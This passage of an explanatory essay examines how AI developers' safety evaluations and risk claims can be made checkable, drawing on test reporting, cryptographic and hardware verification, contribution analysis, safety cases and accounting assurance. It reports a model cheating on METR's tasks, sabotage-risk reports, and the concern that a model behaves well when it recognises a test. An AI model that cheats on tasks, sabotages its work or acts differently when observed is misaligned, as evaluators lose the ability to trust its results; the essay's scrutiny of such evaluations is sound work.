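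Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how the results would have combined to produce a different conclusion. Reed and colleagues accept that a company may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole rather than follow a fixed formula. They ask only for an indicative set of results that would have raised the risk level.

These scores are old by industry standards, and Reed and colleagues warn against treating them as current. They had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a review from that November, records that Anthropic ran its final safety tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released, which answers one of the questions in STREAM's elicitation category. But the institute used its own headings rather than STREAM's, so its review can't show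 how much the overall scores had changed.

### One virology test, two formats

The Virology Capabilities Test is a good example of how far a score depends on the protocol. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, created it to measure how well models troubleshoot laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 report used a version in which the model picks a single answer. By this measure o3 was no better than its predecessor o1. SecureBio recommends a harder version, in which the model has to identify every correct answer:

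| Format | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 59% | 59% |
| All correct answers | 35% | 44% |

A small improvement can look much larger in the harder format, where the model must judge every statement in a question correctly. Suppose each question has five statements and the model judges each one independently. With 81% accuracy on individual statements, it gets all five right 35% of the time. With 85% accuracy, it gets all five right 44% of the time, so a gain of 4 points on each statement becomes a gain of 9 points on the whole question.

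OpenAI stated which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. OpenAI also used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one, so the format may not explain the whole difference. But a reader who saw only the two 59% scores would probably have concluded that the new model was no more dangerous in this respect.

The format also complicates comparisons with people. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Gemini 2.5 Pro's results, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. But the model had taken an easier version of the virology test than the experts had, so that comparison makes it look better than it should.

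### Scoring a model that cheats

In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. The estimates were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

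The rule for scoring cheating has a large effect on the result. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 40 succeed honestly, 30 succeed by cheating and 30 fail. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% (40 out of 70) if the tester discards the cheating attempts. The effect is larger on a time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If success falls by 10 percentage points each time tasks double in length, adding 30 points to the success rate lengthens the time horizon by three doublings, or a factor of eight.

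None of these rules is simply correct. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could never have done the task honestly, which probably understates its ability. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the others, but it may have cheated because they were hard. A developer could publish any one of these figures without making an arithmetical error, but publishing all of them lets readers choose the one that fits their question.

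### Evaluation cards

STREAM covers only one kind of danger, and people have to fill in and score the reports by hand. Evaluation cards are meant to record test results of all kinds in a standard format. Two separate projects use nearly the same name.

In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) designed a short form for developers that links each score to a benchmark, a metric and a prompting method, and has space for safety tests and outside risk assessments. When they filled it in for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Alibaba model, they had to leave the metric blank for six of its 11 capability scores and had nothing to enter under safety. They also want developers to name a team that handles challenges to published claims and to set deadlines for its replies, which is useful because finding an error does little good if nobody has to correct it.

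*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that automatically gathers published results and shows exactly what each score refers to. For example, the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH actually refers to its accuracy on the advanced section of a related benchmark, MATH-500, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Each card shows whether someone could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether other reports agree, but it gives no grade.

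The system covers 5,816 models and about 102,000 results. Of the distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. The settings most often missing were the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the answer is. Where both a developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings on average and the developers supplied none.

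Only one party had published a result for 98.2% of pairs of a model and a benchmark. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the threshold does not account for random variation.

The 96.5% figure may also understate how much developers disclose. The system draws mainly on testing software, leaderboards and contributions from users, so it could miss a setting that a developer mentions deep in a system card. But a reader who has to search a long document for the temperature is not much better off than one who can't find it. Even a complete set of these settings doesn't guarantee that a rerun will give the same score, because the basic list leaves out the hardware and the random seed, the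 number that fixes a program's random choices.

### Letting outsiders run the test

Good documentation helps a reader interpret a score, but recomputing it usually requires access to the model. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off. The model beat all the expert scores on SecureBio's knowledge tests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* again compares the model with PhD-level experts and also covers a version without its usual restrictions. These reports supply several items that STREAM requires and that developers often left out a year earlier. But SecureBio needed OpenAI's permission to test the unreleased models.

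Nobody needs permission to test a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It gave standard errors for its own scores and noted Z.ai's self-reported results alongside its assessment of the model's hacking abilities. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but well behind the strongest closed American models. An American agency may not be neutral about that comparison, but because GLM-5.2's weights are public, anyone with enough computing power and the same test materials can check both CAISI's and Z.ai's figures for it.

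An outsider may also want to know whether the test questions were in the model's training data, because the model could then have memorised the answers. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes several levels of access to training data. At the lowest level, the developer only describes the data. At the second, an outsider can ask whether the data includes a particular document. At higher levels, the developer hands over samples or the whole set. The second level would be enough to look for a test question, though the search could miss a reworded copy.

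Shen and colleagues point out that a description of the data is very hard to verify from the finished model alone, because a model can memorise a text without ever repeating it. It is also much harder to establish that a developer has disclosed all its data than that the disclosed data are genuine. Similarly, an outsider with the right records can confirm that a published test run took place, but can't easily rule out ten worse runs that the developer didn't report.

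### Proving that a model produced a score

Some developers will never publish their weights, and some test questions are too dangerous to release. In principle, a developer could still prove that the model it names produced the score it reports, without revealing the weights or the questions.

To make a model's test score checkable, the developer would first run the model's weights through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the weights. The developer would publish this fingerprint, along with fingerprints of the questions, the answer key and the testing software. It would also fix the settings and the random seed so that the same inputs always give the same answers.

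The developer then runs the test and generates a zero-knowledge proof, a file that shows, without revealing secret inputs, that a calculation was done correctly. The verifier learns that the model and questions matching the published fingerprints produced a score of 44%, but learns nothing else about the weights or the questions. If the true score were 35%, the developer would have no practical way to produce a valid proof of 44%.

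The main obstacle is that generating the proof takes far more computing than running the model, although checking it can be quick. A large model does billions of arithmetic operations for each word it writes, and the proof has to account for all of them. Such a proof is more realistic for a small model that answers multiple-choice questions than for a frontier model that works on a task for hours.

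Hardware attestation is a way to make a reported result checkable with less overhead. A secure chip contains a secret key from its manufacturer. It computes fingerprints of the weights and software that the operator loads, runs the test in a protected area, and signs a statement that links the fingerprints to the result. The verifier checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key. The overhead is fairly small because the chip runs the model more or less normally, but the verifier has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's defences. The developer usually has the chip in its physical possession, so it has the best opportunity to tamper with it.

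| | Cryptographic proof | Hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A mathematical proof of the calculation | A statement signed by the chip |
| What the verifier has to trust | The mathematics and the proof software | The chip's manufacturer and its resistance to tampering |
| Extra computing | Very large | Fairly small |

Neither method is yet routinely used to support published test scores. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists the verification of model properties and verifiable audits as unsolved problems, and describes many of the tools in its catalogue as hypothetical.

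Both methods also leave gaps that a developer could exploit. It could test a weak version of the model and sell a stronger one, unless it also proved that its public service runs the model with the same fingerprint. It could also test 20 versions of a prompt and publish only the proof for the one that suits it. To prevent this, it would still have to register its test plan in advance. If people mark the answers, the proof does not cover their judgement.

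A proof also can't establish that a test is relevant. A developer could produce equally valid proofs that o3 scored 59% on one form of the virology test and 44% on the other. Even if BP had mathematically proved its recordable injury rate at Texas City, the rate would not have indicated the risk of an explosion.

Relevance is a serious weakness of the biological tests in particular. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* estimates that automatically marked question-and-answer benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models quickly reach top scores on these benchmarks, and it is unclear what a high score implies about anyone's ability to build a weapon. Epoch AI still thought Anthropic was largely justified in tightening its safeguards, because the tests had at least shown that the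 danger was plausible. It concluded that reducing the uncertainty much further may require harder tests.

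## How a narrative claim is made checkable

Somebody still has to argue from a test score to a conclusion about danger, and that argument is prose. So are most claims about why accidents fell or whom a programme helped. People who evaluate aid programmes, study historical events or run oil platforms have each developed ways to open such arguments to criticism. Their vocabularies differ, but the steps are much the same:

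1. Split the narrative into separate claims, each of which could be false by itself.
2. Attach the evidence to each claim.
3. State the inference, which is the reason the evidence supports the claim.
4. List rival explanations of the same evidence.
5. State what finding would refute the claim.

Nobody can test "Safety is our first priority" as it stands, but the manufacturer presumably means something like "managers stop production when a machine is dangerous." A checkable version is: "In 2025, whenever a worker reported a dangerous machine, the plant manager stopped it until someone had repaired it." The evidence is the log of reports and the machines' running hours. The inference is that managers who always stop dangerous machines are putting safety ahead of output, because stopping a machine costs money. A rival explanation is that workers report only machines that have already broken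 down, in which case stopping them costs nothing. The claim would be refuted if one machine ran unrepaired for a week after a worker reported it.

The new claim covers much less than the old one, leaving out contractors, chemicals and worn crane hooks that nobody reported. A company may therefore be tempted to keep publishing the old claim after having only the new one checked.

### Theories of change and contribution analysis

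Claims about impact are harder to check because they are about causes. Suppose the manufacturer trains supervisors at its suppliers' factories and reports that "our training has made our suppliers safer". A comparison with similar factories that had no training would be the best evidence, but the manufacturer trained all its suppliers in the same spring.

John Mayne, a Canadian evaluation specialist, developed contribution analysis for cases like this, where he thought an experiment was impractical. *Contribution analysis* (Mayne, 2008) sets out six steps. The evaluator states the causal question, develops a theory of change and the risks to it, gathers the existing evidence, assembles a "contribution story" and the challenges to it, looks for more evidence, and revises the story.

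A theory of change is an account of how a programme is supposed to produce its result, step by step, with the assumptions that each step needs. The manufacturer's might look like this:

| Step | Evidence | Assumption that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors attend the course | Attendance sheets | The factories send the people who run the presses |
| They refit missing machine guards | Purchase orders, dated photographs | The factories can afford guards |
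| The guards stay on | Unannounced visits | Workers on piece rates don't remove them to work faster |
| Fewer workers injure their hands | Clinic records | Injured workers go to the clinic |

A company that counts only attendance and injuries has evidence for the two ends of this chain and none for the middle.

Suppose hand injuries fell from 40 to 22 in a year. The training may have caused this, but the factories may also have lost orders and worked shorter hours, workers may have stopped reporting injuries, or a government inspector may have ordered the guards. Burns help separate these explanations, because machine guards don't prevent them. If burns fell only from 30 to 29, shorter hours and under-reporting are poor explanations, since either should have reduced both kinds of injury. The inspector's order remains a possible explanation until someone finds out when she visited.

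TASO's *Contribution Analysis*, a guide from a British centre for evidence on higher education, gives four conditions for inferring that a programme contributed to a result:

- The programme had a reasoned theory of change.
- Its staff carried out the planned activities.
- Evidence confirms that the expected chain of results occurred.
- The evaluator has assessed the other influences, and has either shown that they mattered little or recognised their share.

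According to BetterEvaluation's *Remembering John Mayne*, Mayne also suggested asking whether the effort was in proportion to the result. If the manufacturer's course lasted two hours, it is unlikely to have caused a 45% drop in hand injuries, even if the rest of the story fits well.

Contribution analysis treats a programme as one of a set of factors that together produce a change. BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis* calls this set a causal package. For example, safety training might have reduced injuries only because an inspector was also visiting. The method can therefore support a company's claim that the training helped, but it can't establish a figure such as "18 injuries prevented".

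The wording of Mayne's steps is also biased. His sixth step is to "revise and strengthen the contribution story", and in his 2019 version, which *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* reproduces, the evaluator looks for additional evidence "to strengthen the contribution claim". An evaluator who took this literally would look only for supporting evidence. BetterEvaluation's diagram is better because its last step leads back to the theory of change. An evaluator who finds that workers removed the guards can then change the theory instead of the story's emphasis.

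### Process tracing

Historians and political scientists often have to explain a single event, such as the start of a war, with no comparison group. One method for this is process tracing, in which the investigator works out what evidence should exist if each explanation were true, then looks for it.

How much a trace proves depends on how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the training made the factories safer. A piece of evidence then turns up that had a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the reader should now believe the claim with probability:

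(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 80%

For example, suppose 100 of 200 such claims are true, and the evidence turns up for 80 of the true claims and 20 of the false ones. A claim that has the evidence is then 80% likely to be true, and a claim that lacks it is 20% likely to be true. If the evidence is equally likely whether a claim is true or false, the probability stays at 50%. A quotation from a grateful supervisor barely changes the probability, because a company that trained hundreds of people could find one whether or not the course worked.

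The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named four kinds of test, which differ in what the investigator learns from success and from failure. The probabilities here are invented, and each row starts from 50%:

| Test | Example | Probability if the training worked | Probability if it didn't | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | A factory owner praises the course | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% | 40% |
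| Hoop | The guards went back on after the course, not before | 0.95 | 0.5 | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | A supervisor's order for guards mentions the course | 0.3 | 0.02 | 94% | 42% |
| Doubly decisive | Guards returned only on the types of machine the course covered | 0.95 | 0.05 | 95% | 5% |

A supervisor's note ordering the guards would be strong evidence, but few supervisors would write one even if the course had persuaded them, so not finding one means little. Finding that the guards went back on after the course would barely support the claim, but finding that they were already back on in February, before an April course, would cast serious doubt on it. A company that wants critics to take its claim seriously should first report hoop tests, such as this check of the dates, because failing one could have ruled the claim out.

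Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, and an evaluator can choose flattering ones. Writing them down still helps, because a critic can replace the 0.02 with 0.2 and see how the conclusion changes. With 0.2, finding the supervisor's order would raise the probability only to 60%.

### Choosing which evidence to show

These calculations assume that the reader sees the evidence whether or not it supports the company. Companies usually show only the evidence that supports them, and this selection can reverse the conclusion.

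Suppose the manufacturer publishes case studies of three suppliers, all of which became safer. Each supplier it looks at has a 0.8 chance of producing a good case study if the training works and a 0.2 chance if it doesn't, independently of the others. The reader again starts at 50%. What the reader should conclude depends on how the manufacturer got to three:

| How the manufacturer chose | Odds that the training works | Probability |
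|---|---|---|
| It looked at three suppliers, and all three improved | 64 to 1 | 98% |
| It looked at ten, and would have printed three good cases whenever it found at least three | About 3 to 1 | 76% |
| It looked at ten, and only three improved | 1 to 256 | 0.4% |

The three case studies could be identical and accurate in every row. In the first row, each one multiplies the odds by four. In the second, they are much weaker evidence because a company with useless training would still find at least three good cases among ten about 32% of the time. In the third, the seven unpublished cases outweigh the three published ones.

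To judge whether a manufacturer's case studies are typical of its suppliers, the reader needs to know how many suppliers it examined, how it chose them and what happened at the rest. Fact-checking the case studies would not show this. A company could also let an outsider choose the cases at random, or name the cases before anyone knows the results. This makes it harder to select only favourable cases, much as registering a test plan makes it harder to report only favourable scores.

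### Safety cases

Safety engineers use the same procedure for claims about the future. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began requiring one for every offshore oil and gas installation after the 1988 explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Because the operator knows the installation best, it has to make the argument, which the regulator then has to examine.

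Engineers usually separate a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. For the tower at BP's Texas City refinery, the main claim might have been "Restarting this unit will not kill anyone." Three smaller claims could support it:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Operators will notice if the tower is overfilling | Tests of the level indicator |
| If it does overflow, a flare will burn off the vapour | Design drawings and an inspection |
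| If the vapour explodes, nobody will be close enough to die | A site plan and a calculation of the blast |

The argument is that any one of these is enough. All three were false in March 2005 because the indicator was faulty, the vent stack had no flare, and occupied trailers stood 121 feet away. An engineer who had to fill in the right-hand column would have struggled with at least the second row.

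Stating the argument also shows how its claims combine, which a reader may not notice from a series of well-supported paragraphs. If three barriers each have a one in ten chance of failing, and they fail independently, all three will fail one time in a thousand. If one cause, such as a cut in the maintenance budget, can disable all of them, the chance could be close to one in ten. Other arguments hold only if every claim is true. Four independent claims that are each 90% likely are all true only about 66% of the time.

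The main claim about an AI model is typically that a particular use of it poses an acceptably low risk. The developer can argue that the model isn't capable of serious harm, that safeguards would prevent such harm, or that the model wouldn't try to cause it. The first argument is the easiest to test while models are weak, because one clear failure on an easy version of the task is good evidence. It gets harder to support as models improve and start passing the tests.

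The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them already know the conclusion. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems, which was responsible for its design, had recently drawn up a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They left about 40% of the hazards open and missed the dangers that led to the fire.

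Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that safety analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe, because people who want to show that it is safe tend to notice the evidence that supports their view. This is good advice, but someone still has to decide whether the system can operate, and a written argument at least gives sceptics something specific to attack. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and call them "risk cases".

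Anthropic made a similar choice of name in 2025, when it piloted a document about the risk that its models would sabotage the work they were given. It called the document a "risk report" rather than an "affirmative case" to emphasise that it was not arguing that it had achieved a predetermined level of risk. The name removes one pressure on the authors, but a company that has already released a model would obviously still prefer to find that the risk is low.

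### METR's reviews of the sabotage reports

METR, the research organisation that produced the three time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. For each major claim, it judges whether Anthropic has supplied adequate information and rigorous reasoning, and then whether it agrees with the claim. METR can therefore accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it.

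METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), from March, covers Claude Opus 4.6. Counting up the ratings in the two reviews gives:

| | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims rated | 16 | 15 |
| Claims with a significant issue in the reasoning | 3 | 8 |
| Claims with a significant issue in the information | 3 | 0 |
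| METR's view of the main conclusion, that the risk is very low | Agreed | Agreed |

Between METR's October and March reviews, Anthropic's presentation of its evidence improved and its reasoning apparently got worse, but the two reviews are not quite comparable. In October METR rated a report that Anthropic had already revised in response to METR's comments. An earlier draft of that review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant. The March review that METR recommends to readers covers Anthropic's report "as originally received". Opus 4.6 was also a more capable model, so it was harder to argue that it could do little harm.

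One of METR's main doubts in March was that Anthropic had not examined deeply enough whether a model may behave well in a test because it has recognised the test. METR wrote that it was more confident in the conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

METR found the fifth step of the procedure weak in both reviews. In October it asked Anthropic to specify which evidence was critical, meaning that a different result would have changed the conclusion. In March it found few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete. Anthropic had also not said, even roughly, how much or what kind of bad behaviour would count as evidence of dangerous goals.

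Redactions also make an argument harder to check, because a reader can't tell whether the hidden text would undermine it. Anthropic (2025) said it had removed text that could help people misuse its models, and commercially sensitive text with too little public benefit to justify publishing it. It gave METR the full version and asked for comments. METR considered what kind of text Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were right, whether they outweighed the public's interest, and whether anything hidden affected METR's disagreements.

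METR found the 2025 redactions justified on balance. It had recommended that Anthropic summarise some redacted information about how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model. The final version disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used to train Opus 4, but it did not include the estimate itself.

METR thought that publishing the five passages redacted in March would not have told the public much more about the risk. Anthropic had attributed four of the redactions to intellectual property, but METR noted that one of these was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. METR also thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. These corrections are small, but a reader with only the public version could not have made them.

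### Sixteen employees

METR also objected in March that Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of Opus 4.6's abilities was a small survey of Anthropic's own staff. The survey was even more important to a separate argument about automated research and development (R&D) in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that February. If AI models could do most research work, progress in weapons or in AI itself might become fast enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or to let models with dangerous goals cause enormous harm. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of such a catastrophe.

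Its argument, in separate steps, was roughly this:

1. Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, even with three months of improvements to the software around it.
2. So it is not close to fully automating AI research.
3. AI research is an early indicator for other fields, so the model is not close to automating those either.
4. Without full automation, the risk is very low.

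The tests gave little support for the first step. Opus 4.6 solved about 21 of 45 hard software problems, which left some doubt about its ability. But it reached or approached the top score on most tasks in one internal set of research tests, and on another it scored 0.613, just above Anthropic's 0.6 threshold for ruling out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. That score doesn't prove equivalence, but it meant the test could no longer rule it out. Anthropic also tracked the pace of improvement between models and thought it had been steady, but with low confidence. It therefore relied mainly on the survey.

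Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could take over an entry-level researcher's job within three months if given better supporting software. It reported that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) explains how Anthropic arrived at that result.

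Five of the 16 had initially given a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. This could well be true, and METR, which saw summaries of the conversations, had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. Some of the other 11 could have misread the question in the opposite direction, and because Anthropic didn't contact them, the number of worrying answers could go down but not up.

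One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. METR thought an accurate summary would have been that one participant had not directly answered and that the other 15, after the follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

The answer options were a bigger problem than the missing answer. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have had to tick the same box. If all 15 had believed it was 45%, Anthropic could have reported the same result, and hardly anyone would call the resulting risk very low.

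Bayes' rule shows how little such a survey can prove. Suppose the true chance is either 1% or 30%, and a reader thinks these equally likely. If the survey had a 90% chance of producing no worrying answers when the true chance is 1%, and a 70% chance when it is 30%, then getting no worrying answers would raise the probability that the true chance is 1% only from 50% to 56%. These figures are invented, but anyone who thinks the survey was strong evidence has to explain why a 30% chance would have produced a clearly different result.

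METR had several other criticisms of the survey:

- Its title and opening told staff that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the table with the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".
- Sixteen people is a small sample.
- People are often bad at judging what AI does for their own work. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

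Staff estimates of how much Opus 4.6 increased their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Differences between their jobs may explain some of that range, but its width also suggests that some of them were guessing.

The later steps of the argument also had gaps. METR thought AI research was probably a good early indicator for other fields, but Anthropic had not explicitly argued for this. METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it. If models wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, progress could still become dangerously fast. Anthropic's argument addressed only full automation, although its own recommendations for the industry, later in the same chapter, cover models that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams.

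METR's ratings for three of the claims show where it thought the argument failed:

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of R&D in key fields | Significant issues | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D is very low | Significant issues | Agree |

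METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish it. METR relied heavily on its own tests of the model, and on months of public use without any credible report that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. Public use is fairly strong evidence against full automation, which would be hard to miss, but weaker evidence about faster research inside a single company, which outsiders might not see. Anthropic also could not have had most of this evidence when it wrote the report. A developer that used the same survey for a more capable model could get the same reassuring result and be wrong.

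METR could make these criticisms because Anthropic had shared the survey questions and answered follow-up queries, under terms that also let Anthropic veto publication. The public report gave the 50% threshold but left out the survey's title, the list of possible answers and the fact that one employee never directly answered.

In the original version of its review, METR (2026) treated the miscounted answer as a significant issue. It dropped that criticism from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. It also dropped a minor complaint that Anthropic had left out the word "modest", which the survey had used to describe the improvements to the model's supporting software. The corrections would make Anthropic's summary of the survey accurate, but they would not make the survey better evidence.

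METR recommended that future surveys offer an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or let staff enter any percentage. It also wanted more participants, neutral wording and a description of how much each person had used the model. Outside the survey, it suggested tracking measures that might give earlier warning, such as how much Anthropic spends on different inputs to AI research.

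A scale with stated percentages would also help readers of the reports. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its broad estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic deserves credit for changing its estimate in response to bad news, but readers can judge the size of the change only if each phrase stands for a stated range. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, however, objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic several times essentially conceded his criticisms and then left its conclusions unchanged.

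## What independent assurance adds

METR could criticise Anthropic's arguments in detail, but it depended on Anthropic for access, and no standard specified how much work it had to do. Accountants have such standards for assurance, where an accountant or other practitioner publishes a conclusion on whether a company's report meets set criteria.

### How an engagement works

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the international standards. IAASB's *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance (ISSA) 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025) lists five things that every engagement needs: three parties (the practitioner, the company responsible for the information and its intended users), a subject, suitable criteria, enough evidence and a written report. If the manufacturer hired an accountant to check its injury rate of 1.2, the work would go roughly like this:

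1. Criteria. The accountant makes sure that there are suitable rules to judge the rate against. They have to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. OSHA's rules for recordable injuries would probably qualify.
2. Scope. She and the manufacturer agree on what her conclusion will cover, such as the 2025 rate for all plants but not the photographs and quotations around it.
3. Materiality. She decides how large an error would matter. In IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025), a misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence users' decisions.
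4. Evidence. She examines records, interviews staff and recalculates the rate.
5. Conclusion. She writes a report with a standard form of words.

Suppose she decides that an error of more than 10% would matter. One missing case would then be immaterial, because logging 12 cases instead of 13 makes the rate only 8% too low. Two missing cases would be material, because logging 12 instead of 14 makes it 14% too low. Even one missing case could be material if a manager had hidden it on purpose.

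Where the assurer looks for evidence matters as much as how much she collects. If she finds a medical form for each of the 12 cases in the log, she has shown that those cases are real, but there may have been others. To find missing cases, she has to start from another record, such as the 400 visits that workers made to the plant's clinic. Suppose 20 of those visits were for recordable injuries and the clerk logged only 12, so that the true rate is 2.0. A random sample of 25 visits has a 41% chance of including at least one of the eight missing cases, and a sample of 120 has a 94% chance.

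### Limited and reasonable assurance

A reader can tell the two grades of assurance apart by the wording:

| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the report is not fairly presented | "In our opinion", the report is fairly presented |
| Where the practitioner looks for risks of error | In each disclosure, such as the injury rate | In each assertion behind a disclosure, such as that the log includes every case |
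| Amount of work | Less | More |

The limited conclusion is worded as a double negative, so a practitioner who had done very little checking could truthfully write it. A limited assurance report therefore also has to summarise the work done and warn that the assurance is "substantially lower" than in a reasonable engagement. For the injury rate, a limited engagement might involve interviewing the clerk, comparing the rate with last year's and checking 25 clinic visits. A reasonable engagement might involve checking 120 visits and testing how each plant records injuries. The standards leave these sample sizes to the practitioner's judgement.

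Neither grade of assurance is a guarantee. The practitioner is more likely to miss fraud than an honest mistake, because people who commit fraud may forge documents or agree on a false story. If she finds a material error and the company won't correct it, she can qualify her conclusion or, if the error undermines the whole report, give an adverse one. If she can't get enough evidence, she can decline to give a conclusion.

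A clean conclusion may also cover much less than readers assume. In one of the IAASB's model reports, the conclusion covers only two prose sections, on governance and risk management, and three emissions figures. The practitioner reads the rest of the annual report for contradictions but gives no assurance on it. Nobody has examined the previous year's figures printed alongside the current ones.

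### Prose and forecasts

Companies have long used a general standard, ISAE 3000, for assurance on sustainability reports. The IAASB issued a dedicated standard, ISSA 5000, in November 2024. It takes effect for periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, according to IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), so a company whose financial year starts in January will first need it for its report on 2027. Practitioners will keep using ISAE 3000 for other subjects (IAASB fact sheet, 2025), which presumably include most of what an AI developer puts in a system card.

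Both standards allow assurance on narrative claims. Under ISSA 5000, misstatements can be qualitative as well as numerical, and they include omitting or obscuring information (IAASB, 2025). If the manufacturer spends two pages on its new machine guards and mentions a rise in injuries only in a footnote, the accountant can object even though every sentence is true.

The accountant can't do much to check "Safety is our first priority", because a vague expectation doesn't provide suitable criteria. She can ask the manufacturer to delete the sentence, replace it with a checkable claim about stopping dangerous machines, or leave it outside the scope of her work. The last option is the easiest for the manufacturer, but a reader who sees her signature at the back may think she checked the sentence too.

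Assurance practitioners cannot check a forecast against records of the outcome, because those records do not exist yet. Antonis Diolas of the accountancy body ACCA told The Accountant that assurance on a forecast covers how the company prepared and disclosed it, not whether it will come true. According to ACCA's magazine AB, practitioners consider whether the assumptions fit outside evidence and agree with the company's other disclosures, and whether they show signs of bias. For reasonable assurance, they also test how managers developed the forecast.

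Suppose the manufacturer plans to halve its emissions by 2030 and assumes that it can buy enough renewable electricity. A practitioner could find that the company has signed no contracts for that electricity and has budgeted for gas instead. But if the paperwork is consistent, the company can get a clean conclusion and then miss the target completely, and the practitioner would have no reason to retract the conclusion. The IAASB's model reports include a warning that a climate plan may rest on hypothetical events that are not necessarily expected to occur.

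Companies that have to publish sustainability reports under the European Union's simplified rules must still obtain limited assurance, and the European Commission has to adopt a standard for it by 1 July 2027 (Accountancy Europe, 2026). The Commission can no longer adopt standards for reasonable assurance, which is the stronger grade (EY, *CSRD simplified*, 2026). Companies can still pay for reasonable assurance, but EU law no longer provides a way to make it the norm.

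### When the company doesn't choose its auditor

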